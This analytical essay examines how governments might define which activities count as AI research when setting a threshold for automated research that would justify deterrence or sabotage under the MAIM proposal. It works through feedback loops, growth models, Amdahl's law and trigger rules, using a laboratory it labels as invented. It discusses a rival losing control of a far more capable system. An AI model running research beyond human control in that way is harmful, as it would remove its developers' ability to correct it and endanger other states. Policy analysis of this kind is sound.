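# Which activities count as AI research when states set a threshold for its automation

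## What the threshold is and why its scope is disputed

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that produces new or more capable AI systems. People once did all of it, but the companies that build the most capable systems now give a growing share to their existing systems, and several hope to automate the rest. Some strategists want states to treat fully automated AI research as a threshold. A government that saw a rival cross it would consider itself entitled to respond, even by sabotaging the rival's project.

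The *automation threshold* is the stated degree of automation at which that entitlement begins. It only makes sense together with a *boundary*, the rule for which activities count as AI research. Two governments with different boundaries can disagree about whether a company is right to say "AI systems now do all of our AI research." All lists of these activities include writing the code that trains a model, but they differ on whether to include keeping the data centre running, designing chips, preparing training material and making the finished system safe.

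### Why a rival's automated research could alarm a state

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens its collection of quoted definitions with the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself and so set off an "intelligence explosion". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats this idea as a national security problem. Its example is an AI system that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace. Ten thousand copies would, in theory, do the work of a million researchers who never stop. The paper does not claim that progress would speed up a millionfold, but it notes that even a tenfold gain overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

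They call this an *intelligence recursion*, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. The more common term, *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), refers to AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation helping to build the next. People who use this term disagree about how much human involvement it allows.

A state watching such a project across a border has reason to worry whether it goes well or badly. If it goes well, the rival may gain weapons nobody else can match. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are, missile defences that could stop a retaliatory strike, and cyberweapons that disable a country's infrastructure all at once. If it goes badly, the rival loses control of a system far more capable than the people who built it, and the damage could spread across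 the border. Promises do little to ease these worries, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. The paper adds that a recursion would give even allies reason for alarm, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

How much of this a government should believe is debatable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics to whom Hendrycks and Khoja reply, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives a similar gap in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could make a gap of months unbridgeable. That holds only if automated research compounds, and experts disagree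 about whether it does.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of the split. It reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One group of participants expected rapid progress toward systems far beyond human ability, while the other expected a plateau because some tasks would resist automation and hold up the rest. Each side could explain away evidence against its view, so new data may not settle the matter in time. Still, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now, which is probably enough for a defence ministry to act on.

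### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would make it common knowledge that they will disable a rival's AI project if it looks like a bid for dominance or runs a serious risk of losing control. Their responses could escalate from espionage to covert interference, open cyberattack and, in the worst case, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, since large AI projects are hard to hide and harder to protect. They think states should now make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, placing data centres far from cities and opening projects to inspection.

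MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The difference from nuclear deterrence gives critics their best argument. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues point out that a state which halts its programme under threat loses the same thing as a state whose programme a rival has wrecked, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still influence a determined state, because it attaches the heaviest risk to the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, and so pushes the state toward methods that alarm its rivals less.

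That reply assumes a developer can tell which of its daily activities belong to the method, since otherwise it cannot avoid the method. The dispute over speed raises the same problem. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that a recursion might finish in days or weeks and leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that if those are wrong, states could commit to earlier red lines. But an earlier line would fall somewhere in partial automation, where it matters even more which tasks count.

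Hendrycks and colleagues reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a threshold because they consider the term too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations, and they defend some deliberate ambiguity. Their example of a clear violation is a huge fleet of AI systems that engineers the next generation entirely on its own. It is less clear whether the threshold would be crossed in a likelier case, where AI systems choose the experiments and write the code while people still run the data centre, buy the data and approve the largest training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers, which means that somebody has to be able to tell what the other data centres are doing.

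### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the best current capability. No complete account exists of the work that goes into building one. Toner and colleagues write that any conversation about automating AI research should ideally begin with a detailed picture of its activities, but that little research or data is available to provide one. The main stages are fairly well known, though in practice they overlap and later ones lead back to earlier ones.

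Research scientists first propose changes to a model's design or to the way it learns, and somebody decides which proposals deserve scarce computing time. The team tries the promising ones in experiments, many of them small training runs. An engineer writes the code, starts the run and watches for crashes, and then the team works out why the result differed from what they expected.

The model also needs data. Staff collect and filter large quantities of text, code and images, or use existing models to generate more. They also build *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are automatically scored tasks that a model practises during training.

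All of this depends on software that divides the training among thousands of chips, recovers when some of them fail and gets more work out of the rest. Some of these programs are specific to AI, but others, such as those for storage, networking and scheduling, could be used at any large technology company. Infrastructure engineering and ordinary software development belong at this stage, and people dispute whether they count as AI research because they overlap with work in the rest of the industry.

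The main training run comes next, in which the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. A big run can fill a large data centre for weeks or months. It needs little human work while it goes smoothly and a great deal when something breaks. Staff then evaluate the model by measuring its performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), looking for dangerous abilities and checking its behaviour. *Alignment research*, the work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, belongs partly to evaluation and partly to the earlier stage of ideas and experiments, since a new alignment method is often a new way of training. Researchers use the evaluation results to develop the next round of ideas.

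All of this work runs on chips. Other companies do most of the chip design and manufacturing, which takes years, but the supply determines how many experiments a developer can run and how large the final model can be. Automated science in other fields, such as drug discovery, is not part of the sequence and affects AI development only when its results feed back into it, for instance as a better material for chips.

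Toner and colleagues list the core work in roughly rising order of difficulty for machines: software and hardware engineering (including chip design and the management of computing clusters), conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. At the time of the workshop, AI systems were helping most with engineering, particularly coding. Full automation would also have to include the hardest functions, and they warn that outsiders may see little evidence of progress on those until shortly before full automation happens. They put fundraising, hiring, buying hardware and managing office space outside the core functions, although no company does AI research without them.

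### Five definitions side by side

Five texts are natural starting points for defining the threshold. Two are the 2025 paper that introduced MAIM and the CSET report. The third is a statement in which scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The fourth is OpenAI's post of 21 September 2026, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The fifth is "The Last AI Built by Humans", which Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere put online in September 2026. This paper has not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*

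| Text | Degree of automation | Activities in scope | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full: AI systems collectively design the next generation | "AI research and development", without a list | Whether data, chips and data-centre work belong |
| Beijing statement | Any degree, unless people both approve and assist | A system's copying or improvement of itself | How much human assistance is enough |
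| Toner and colleagues | Any use of AI that speeds up the work, up to AI driving the entire process | Data, algorithms, training procedures, hardware design and manufacture, tools for models | How indirect a contribution can be and still count |
| OpenAI | A matter of degree, with "fully autonomous" at the far end | Development of later generations of AI | Which decisions people must keep |
| Duan and colleagues | Five levels, from executing human-made procedures to refining the methods of improvement | Any improvement that lasts and passes to successor systems | Which level should alarm anyone |

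Most of the public argument has been about the column on automation. The Associated Press found, as Mint relayed, that leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some apply the term whenever AI gives any feedback on improving a model, and others only when AI pursues that goal fully autonomously. Under the looser definition, it has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. It has not yet happened under the stricter definition. A government that hears a foreign company announce recursive self-improvement therefore learns very little until it knows which sense the company means. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses both senses and labels them. Cunningham quotes his "maximalist" version, an AI system smart enough to design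 its successor on its own, and his "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the laboratories' productivity.

Anthropic's formal definition, in the same collection, refers to a system *capable of* fully autonomously designing and developing its successor, whereas an intelligence recursion is something a developer actually does. A company that had such a system but kept people involved at every stage would meet the first definition and not the second.

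OpenAI's position depends heavily on the word "fully". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the September post as saying that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", and the company opposes pursuing it until that is safe. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) summarizes the post as describing RSI as a process in which AI systems take on a larger part of developing later generations. By that description, OpenAI is well into RSI. Fortune (2026) reports the company's own figure for mid-August, when its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI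 researcher by March 2028. The ratio does not show that machines do three quarters of the research, since an agent's workday may not be worth as much as a person's. But a company can hand over much of the effort and still say that its work falls short of fully autonomous RSI, because people choose the direction.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement should specify how much humans are involved and where. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, gives a small example. Nine core contributors each rated 11 categories of their own research and development tasks on a five-level scale of autonomy. The assigned levels ran from 2 to 4, and the team concluded that autonomy is better described task by task than as one level for the whole workflow. The contributors were judging their own project, so the particular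 scores deserve little weight. The variation between tasks is more believable, and it is a problem for any threshold defined by a single adjective such as "autonomous".

The Beijing formula avoids the adjective by requiring both human approval and human assistance. Approving each new generation would not satisfy it if AI systems did all the work, and even a small change that a system made to itself without approval would violate it. This suits states that fear losing control of AI. The formula is less useful to a state that fears being overtaken, because it sets no minimum for assistance, and a rival could keep a few people helping with a process that AI systems otherwise run.

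The activities in scope have received less attention, and the differences over them are larger. The CSET definition includes the design and manufacture of hardware, to the extent that they contribute to improving AI, and it reserves "full automation" for the case in which AI systems drive the entire process. Read literally, this means that a company whose AI systems did all of its own work would still fall short of full automation as long as people worked in the chip factories. Toner and colleagues surely did not write the definition as a trigger for sabotage, and elsewhere in the report they use the narrower set of tasks on the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories among the things a state might interfere with to stop a rival, but do not say whether an automated chip factory would be part of a recursion.

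Other writers define the scope differently. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whom Cunningham also quotes, write of systems that could substitute for any *remote* research worker at a leading AI company, which excludes workers who handle machines in person. Holden Karnofsky's version includes every human activity needed to speed up science and technology in general. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London who thinks the whole prospect is nonsense, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and its hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He meant this as an objection, but as a definition it is one of the broadest available, and a state that adopted it would wait a very long time before responding.

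According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), Duan and colleagues define their levels by what an AI controls: the execution of improvements, the strategy, the experience it learns from, its adaptation after deployment and finally the inherited mechanisms of improvement. CNA reports that they apply the scheme to software engineering, robotics and scientific discovery, and expect progress to be harder in the latter two. The scale therefore measures autonomy but gives little indication of danger. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for robots, places its own method at the first three levels. A rule that set the threshold at level 3 would cover that project as well as the frontier laboratories.

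### What governments have agreed

None of the five texts comes from a government, and the two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have only begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported that month. China's statement a day later called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The two governments do not yet use the same name for their talks, so they are presumably some way from agreeing on a common list of research activities.

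Developers in both countries are working toward the automation that the list would describe. Besides OpenAI's target for 2028, CNA reports that the Chinese company Z.ai will put about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising round into its next models and a "fully self-training system". OpenAI has asked for shared measures of progress toward RSI and for rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would leave each government to decide whether to write the standards into law and does not intend them as a licensing system. Shared measures would require someone to decide what to count, so they may be the most practical route to a boundary proposed so far. However, triggering a review inside a company is much less serious than exposing the company to attack, and a definition good enough for the first purpose may be far too loose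 for the second.

### Too narrow or too broad

If the boundary is too narrow and covers only the choice of experiments and the writing of training code, a developer could automate its cluster engineering, data production and chip design without coming any nearer to the threshold. It could also exempt some of the remaining work by *relabeling* it, or describing the same work under a category the rule doesn't cover. For example, OpenAI's ratio counts effort in the research organization, so transferring staff and agents to another department would change the number even if their work stayed the same. Hendrycks and Khoja see a warning in tax law, which they call one of the only areas of law that does without loose standards such as "reasonable", and a particularly fragile one.

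Widening the definition to include every activity that contributes to AI progress would bring in chip factories, cloud computing, much of the software industry and some of materials science. These activities also serve other purposes. Chips are used in AI laboratories, but also in weather forecasting and film studios, and a programmer who speeds up a database helps every bank that rents it as well as the laboratory that does. A threat to sabotage "AI research" defined this broadly would therefore apply to a large part of a modern economy, including the consumer services that Hendrycks and colleagues set out to protect.

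## How each activity speeds up later AI development

A government fears a rival's automated AI research because each improvement could bring the next one sooner. One possible test for the list is therefore how much automating an activity speeds up later AI progress. This test avoids disputes over the word "research" and ties the boundary to what alarms other states. However, it measures degree, and a threshold needs a yes or no for each activity. The test clearly includes keeping a training cluster running and excludes decorating the office, but most of the contested activities help a little, or help a great deal several years later.

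A *feedback loop* is a path by which AI output speeds up later AI development. To apply the test, a state would have to know which loops an activity contributes to, how strong they are and how long each takes to complete.

### Three loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three such paths.

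In the *software loop*, AI systems improve training methods, data and the techniques that get more out of a finished model, and the better models then do the next round of work. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, based on past training runs. Improvements that don't require training a model from scratch, such as better tools or a short round of further training, arrive much faster.

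The *chip technology loop* involves research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. If AI systems did this research, later AI systems would run on better chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing enough chips to matter takes far longer. Davidson and colleagues approximate the time needed to make as many chips as already exist by how long Nvidia's AI chip revenue takes to double, which has been about 12 months. This proxy is crude because revenue also rises with prices. A developer that got the first batch would also benefit earlier. Factories need further months to adopt a new manufacturing technique.

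In the *chip production loop*, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. The extra chips train better AI systems, which design better robots. This loop has the longest delay because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in the same order. AI companies can record their own workflows and use them as training data, and software work needs no physical equipment. Chip researchers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas in the physical world.

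The slower loops look more likely to lead to accelerating progress, though. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that full automation does so at about 50 per cent for the software loop alone, 65 per cent for chip technology alone and 80 per cent for chip production alone. The chance is 75 per cent for the first two together and 90 per cent for all three. They call these estimates very rough and leave out regulation and conflict. The slower loops rank higher because each past doubling of hardware research yielded about five doublings of computation per dollar, and robots that can build robots can double their number without any new ideas.

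The ranking of activities depends on how far ahead a government looks. For a government that fears a surprise within months, software work is nearly all that matters, but chip factories may matter more over the next decade. Davidson and colleagues think it fairly plausible that the first two loops will prove too weak, and that progress will start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up only as automated factories multiply. In that case, a threshold that covered only software work would be crossed years before the speedup, and the state would have no measure left to detect it.

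They admit that counting three loops is somewhat arbitrary. Training data that requires physical experiments feeds the software loop, but slowly. Basic materials science feeds the chip technology loop, sometimes after very long delays. They think these slow components contribute only a little to progress, which is a reason to give automated science in other fields little weight under the test.

Better models also speed up AI development by earning money, which buys chips and data for still better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if nobody found a better algorithm. Taken literally, the test would therefore count the work of a company's sales team as AI research. The natural fix is to count only effects that come through scientific and engineering work,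 and to weight them by strength and delay. That is sensible, but governments could choose different rules.

### The growth model

The software loop has attracted the most analysis because it could move fastest. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level. By one measure A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, came to need only a seven-hundredth of the computation. Let L stand for research labour and c for a constant. Then:

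growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate; λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team achieves half the growth rate once A has risen fourfold.

While people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. A team of constant size therefore makes slower and slower progress, and growth stays steady only if the team keeps expanding. In steady growth, the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L equals λ/β, so researchers can estimate λ/β from the historical growth rates of A and L.

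Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. With L = kA, where k is a constant, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates without any more chips or people. If it is less than 1, progress slows down.

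Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

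A ratio below 1 might not reassure a rival. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the ratio is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. If the ratio is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

### What the estimates show

Most published figures for the ratio come from fields other than the training of large language models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has produced several of them. Forethought collects these and adds its own. Davidson and colleagues also report an estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden that includes kinds of software progress besides efficiency.

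| Estimate | λ/β | Basis and caution |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Efficiency of training only |
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.8 | Distant from current AI |
| Epoch AI, linear programming | 1.1 | Distant from current AI |
| Epoch AI, reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Measures data needed, not computation |
| Epoch AI, logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | Distant from current AI |
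| Forethought, algorithms in general | about 4 | 28% yearly efficiency gain over 7% yearly growth in programmers and graduates |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Adjusted for gains other than efficiency |
| Forethought, overall guess | 1 to 4 | Falls to 0.5 to 2 with fixed chips |
| Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 | Assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year |

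Both wide ranges include 1, so they don't show whether the software loop would accelerate on its own. Epoch's image-recognition figure also measures the wrong thing, because it tracks how much less compute a model needs for training, while the loop depends on AI researchers needing less compute to run or getting better at their work.

The value of 1 in the last row is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues get it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and they collected several different estimates of the first. If research effort triples each year, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives a ratio of 1, the tenfold gain that one Epoch analyst estimates for all of software gives 2.1, and the 1.5-fold gain that Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for small models gives 0.4. The growth rate of research effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI reported in July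 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share is now substantial, research effort is growing faster than threefold a year and the ratio is lower.

### Computing power for experiments

All of these estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing quickly. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, combines two trends. The computing capacity available for AI has doubled every seven months, and better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these trends double *effective compute*, which is computing capacity multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, about every 3.7 months. Computing capacity accounts for slightly more than half of that growth.

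The dispute is over how much of the other half also depends on chips. An algorithmic idea is worth little until somebody tests it, and testing takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might soon have far more ideas than they could test. If so, estimates of λ/β from historical data are too high, because some of the gains attributed to people came from the growing stock of chips.

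Suppose the model is extended so that research effort combines labour and experimental computing, with labour accounting for a third, roughly the share of training costs that one estimate assigns to researchers' salaries. If AI multiplies the labour while experimental computing stays fixed, only a third of λ counts, so a ratio of 1.4 falls to about 0.5 and the feedback loop dies out. But if better software reduces the computing needed for experiments in the same proportion as the computing needed to run AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the ratio returns to 1.4.

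The main question is whether useful experiments will need less computing power, and Eth and Davidson think many will. If a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. They point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and move to methods that need little computing. Eth and Davidson make a similar argument about the months it takes to train a new model. If efficiency rises thirtyfold, a developer can cut the training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more powerful.

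The best evidence on the other side comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the first and longest phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. That suggests some advances help only in big runs, which need just as much compute when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this view, in which capability stops rising soon after the supply of chips does, however good the algorithms become. They also offer another possible explanation for the gap, which is that developers may have looked for large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips every year.

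Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the paper, earlier tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing, using changes in the relative price of the two, but the result was inconclusive. A laboratory could measure this better by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more chips, or more easily by asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many of either. Until somebody does this, a state can't know whether its list should concentrate on the people who have ideas or on everything that yields more computing from a given budget. If computing is the bottleneck, cluster engineering and chip design should rank higher on the list, and writing experiment code lower.

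### What one slow activity does to the whole

Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work, each step waiting for the one before. AI makes 80 of those days 100 times faster, so they shrink to 0.8 of a day, while the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 20.8 days, and it is only 4.8 times faster than before. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

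Here f is the share of the work that speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the work as a whole. Infinitely fast AI would raise S only to 5, because 20 of the original 100 days would remain.

If the remaining 20 per cent is an activity that the boundary leaves out, the developer can automate everything on the list and still go only 4.8 times faster. A state that responded at that point would be reacting to a significant speedup, but one much smaller than the hundredfold research pace that makes an intelligence recursion frightening. When the developer makes the omitted activity 100 times faster too, the pace rises by a further factor of about 21, but nothing on the list changes. A state that omits a slow activity because people still do it may therefore omit the one whose automation matters most. Cunningham quotes Charles Jones making the same point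 about whole economies, where growth accelerates only after machines take over "the vast majority of the weak links".

The formula holds only when research needs every task in fixed proportions, which Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats as one extreme of a broader model. His model depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good and cheap they are at those tasks, and a parameter, θ (theta), for how badly a weak task holds back the rest. In the strictest case his equation reduces to Amdahl's law, with s as the machines' cost advantage over people. With the same 80 per cent and the same hundredfold advantage, a θ of −1 gives a speed-up of about 13. A θ close to zero gives about 40, because a laboratory can largely make up for a weak task by doing more of the others. Nobody has measured θ for AI research, so the same degree of automation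 could mean a fivefold or a fortyfold acceleration.

Developers can also drop tasks. If half of the 20 slow days are spent on large confirmation experiments and a laboratory trusts small experiments instead, the project shrinks to 10.8 days and the speed-up nearly doubles, to 9.3. Tasks that people perform today for safety or out of habit are the easiest to drop, which matters for a boundary that relies on a human step to keep a project below the threshold.

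Slow work that happens in parallel doesn't fit the formula either. While a new chip factory is being built, laboratories keep running experiments on the chips they have. The factory's delay limits how much computing they will have in three years' time. Counting factory construction as part of the 20 per cent would be a mistake in both arithmetic and policy, and would make automated research look harmless.

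Amdahl's law applies within the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary computations, only one of which AI can improve. As that one comes to need little compute, the other accounts for nearly all the compute used, and the acceleration stalls. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI should help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as with the speed of a program, and least where it takes many, as with a new model design.

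### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also made the most recent attempt to measure the software loop as it operates today. They multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, the ratio λ/β, which they set at 1. The second is the effect of software efficiency on capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much one additional point raises research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

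They therefore work out what it would take for the loop to sustain itself. With the other two numbers fixed, one point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. They then compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that using Claude had made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that comes to about 9 per cent a point, compounded, well short of the required 15 per cent. By this reckoning, each point of progress adds a little over half the research effort needed for the next. Research still moves faster than it would without AI, but progress would keep slowing if people stopped adding chips and staff.

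The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If the ratio is 1.8 or more, 9 per cent is enough for the loop to sustain itself already, and 1.8 lies inside both of the wide ranges in the table. But the 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. If productivity only doubled over the same 16 points, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point. In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, two researchers from the Cunningham paper call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

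The feedback loop between AI and its own development is probably strengthening, since better models do more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, beat the company's human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for 2025 Claude models. Lines of code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though code is easy to produce in bulk and its volume is a weak measure of discovery.

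Sceptics look at what AI agents find when they work alone. In July 2026 METR published a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further one per cent cost about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models started from a highly optimized record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far. One small contest is weak evidence about a frontier laboratory, but it fits the argument in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the agent can reach only the low-hanging fruit, its early successes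 overstate what it will do later.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common inference that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. Cunningham and colleagues formalize this doubt by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. They think that in the near term the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate by themselves, with rapid gains in programming and mathematics and slow ones in messier fields. Some spillover is possible, for example if an automated researcher discovered a much more efficient way to learn. Of the weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, cyberweapons lie closest to the narrow abilities, since it is easy to test whether a program can break into a computer. Tracking submarines and shooting down missiles also require sensors, field tests and factories, so a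 software loop alone would probably deliver those capabilities much later.

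## How widening or narrowing the list moves the trigger

The feedback test gives a government reasons to put an activity on its list or leave it off, but the effect of adding one depends on the rule that uses the list. A longer list makes a ban stricter. If states agreed that no AI system may carry out a listed activity without a person in charge, every new entry would forbid something that used to be lawful. MAIM contains no such ban. Instead, a state responds once a rival has automated its research to some degree, and a longer list can leave the rival further from that degree.

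Most descriptions of the threshold amount to an *all* trigger, which fires when AI systems do every activity on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, describe fully autonomous research, and Anthropic describes a system that designs and develops its own successor. Adding an activity to the list can only delay an all trigger, because AI then has one more activity to take over. An *any* trigger fires as soon as AI takes over one listed activity, so additions can only bring it forward.

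A *share* trigger fires when AI does a stated fraction of all the listed work. If w is the amount of work in an activity and a is the fraction of it that AI does, the share is:

S = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Adding an activity raises S if AI does a larger share of that activity than of the rest of the list, and lowers it if AI does a smaller share. The same addition could make the rule stricter this year and laxer in three years if people kept doing the added work while AI took over everything else on the list.

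A government that wanted more time for its own laboratories could exploit the confusion by proposing to add chip factories to a trigger that requires every listed activity to be automated. The addition could delay the trigger, yet the government would sound tougher than the other negotiators.

### One invented laboratory under each rule

The laboratory and all the figures in the following table are invented. One unit is a month of work for a skilled person.

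| Activity | Units of work | Done by AI | Units done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core experiments | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Infrastructure | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| Training data | 250 | 98% | 245 |
| Safety research | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Chip design | 150 | 30% | 45 |

Suppose a rival state sets its line at 90 per cent. Under an "all" or "any" trigger, an activity counts as automated once AI does 90 per cent of it. A share trigger is met once AI does 90 per cent of the listed work as a whole.

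| List | Share done by AI | Share trigger | All trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core experiments only | 90.0% | Fires | Fires |
| Core, infrastructure, data | 94.7% | Fires | Fires |
| The same plus safety research | 92.9% | Fires | Does not fire |
| All five | 83.5% | Does not fire | Does not fire |

The laboratory does the same work in every row of the table. Going from one activity to three raises the automated share by almost five percentage points, and going from three to five lowers it by eleven. An "any" trigger fires for every list in the table because AI already does 90 per cent of the core experiments. It would fail to fire only if the list were limited to safety research and chip design.

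The choice of rule also affects how long the rival waits. Suppose AI's share of safety research reaches 90 per cent within a year and its share of chip design grows by ten points a year, while the other three activities stay as they are. With all five activities on the list, the share trigger fires during the fourth year. The all trigger fires after six years, when AI does 90 per cent of chip design too. Until the chosen trigger fires, the laboratory could be automating nearly all its software work without giving anyone grounds to respond.

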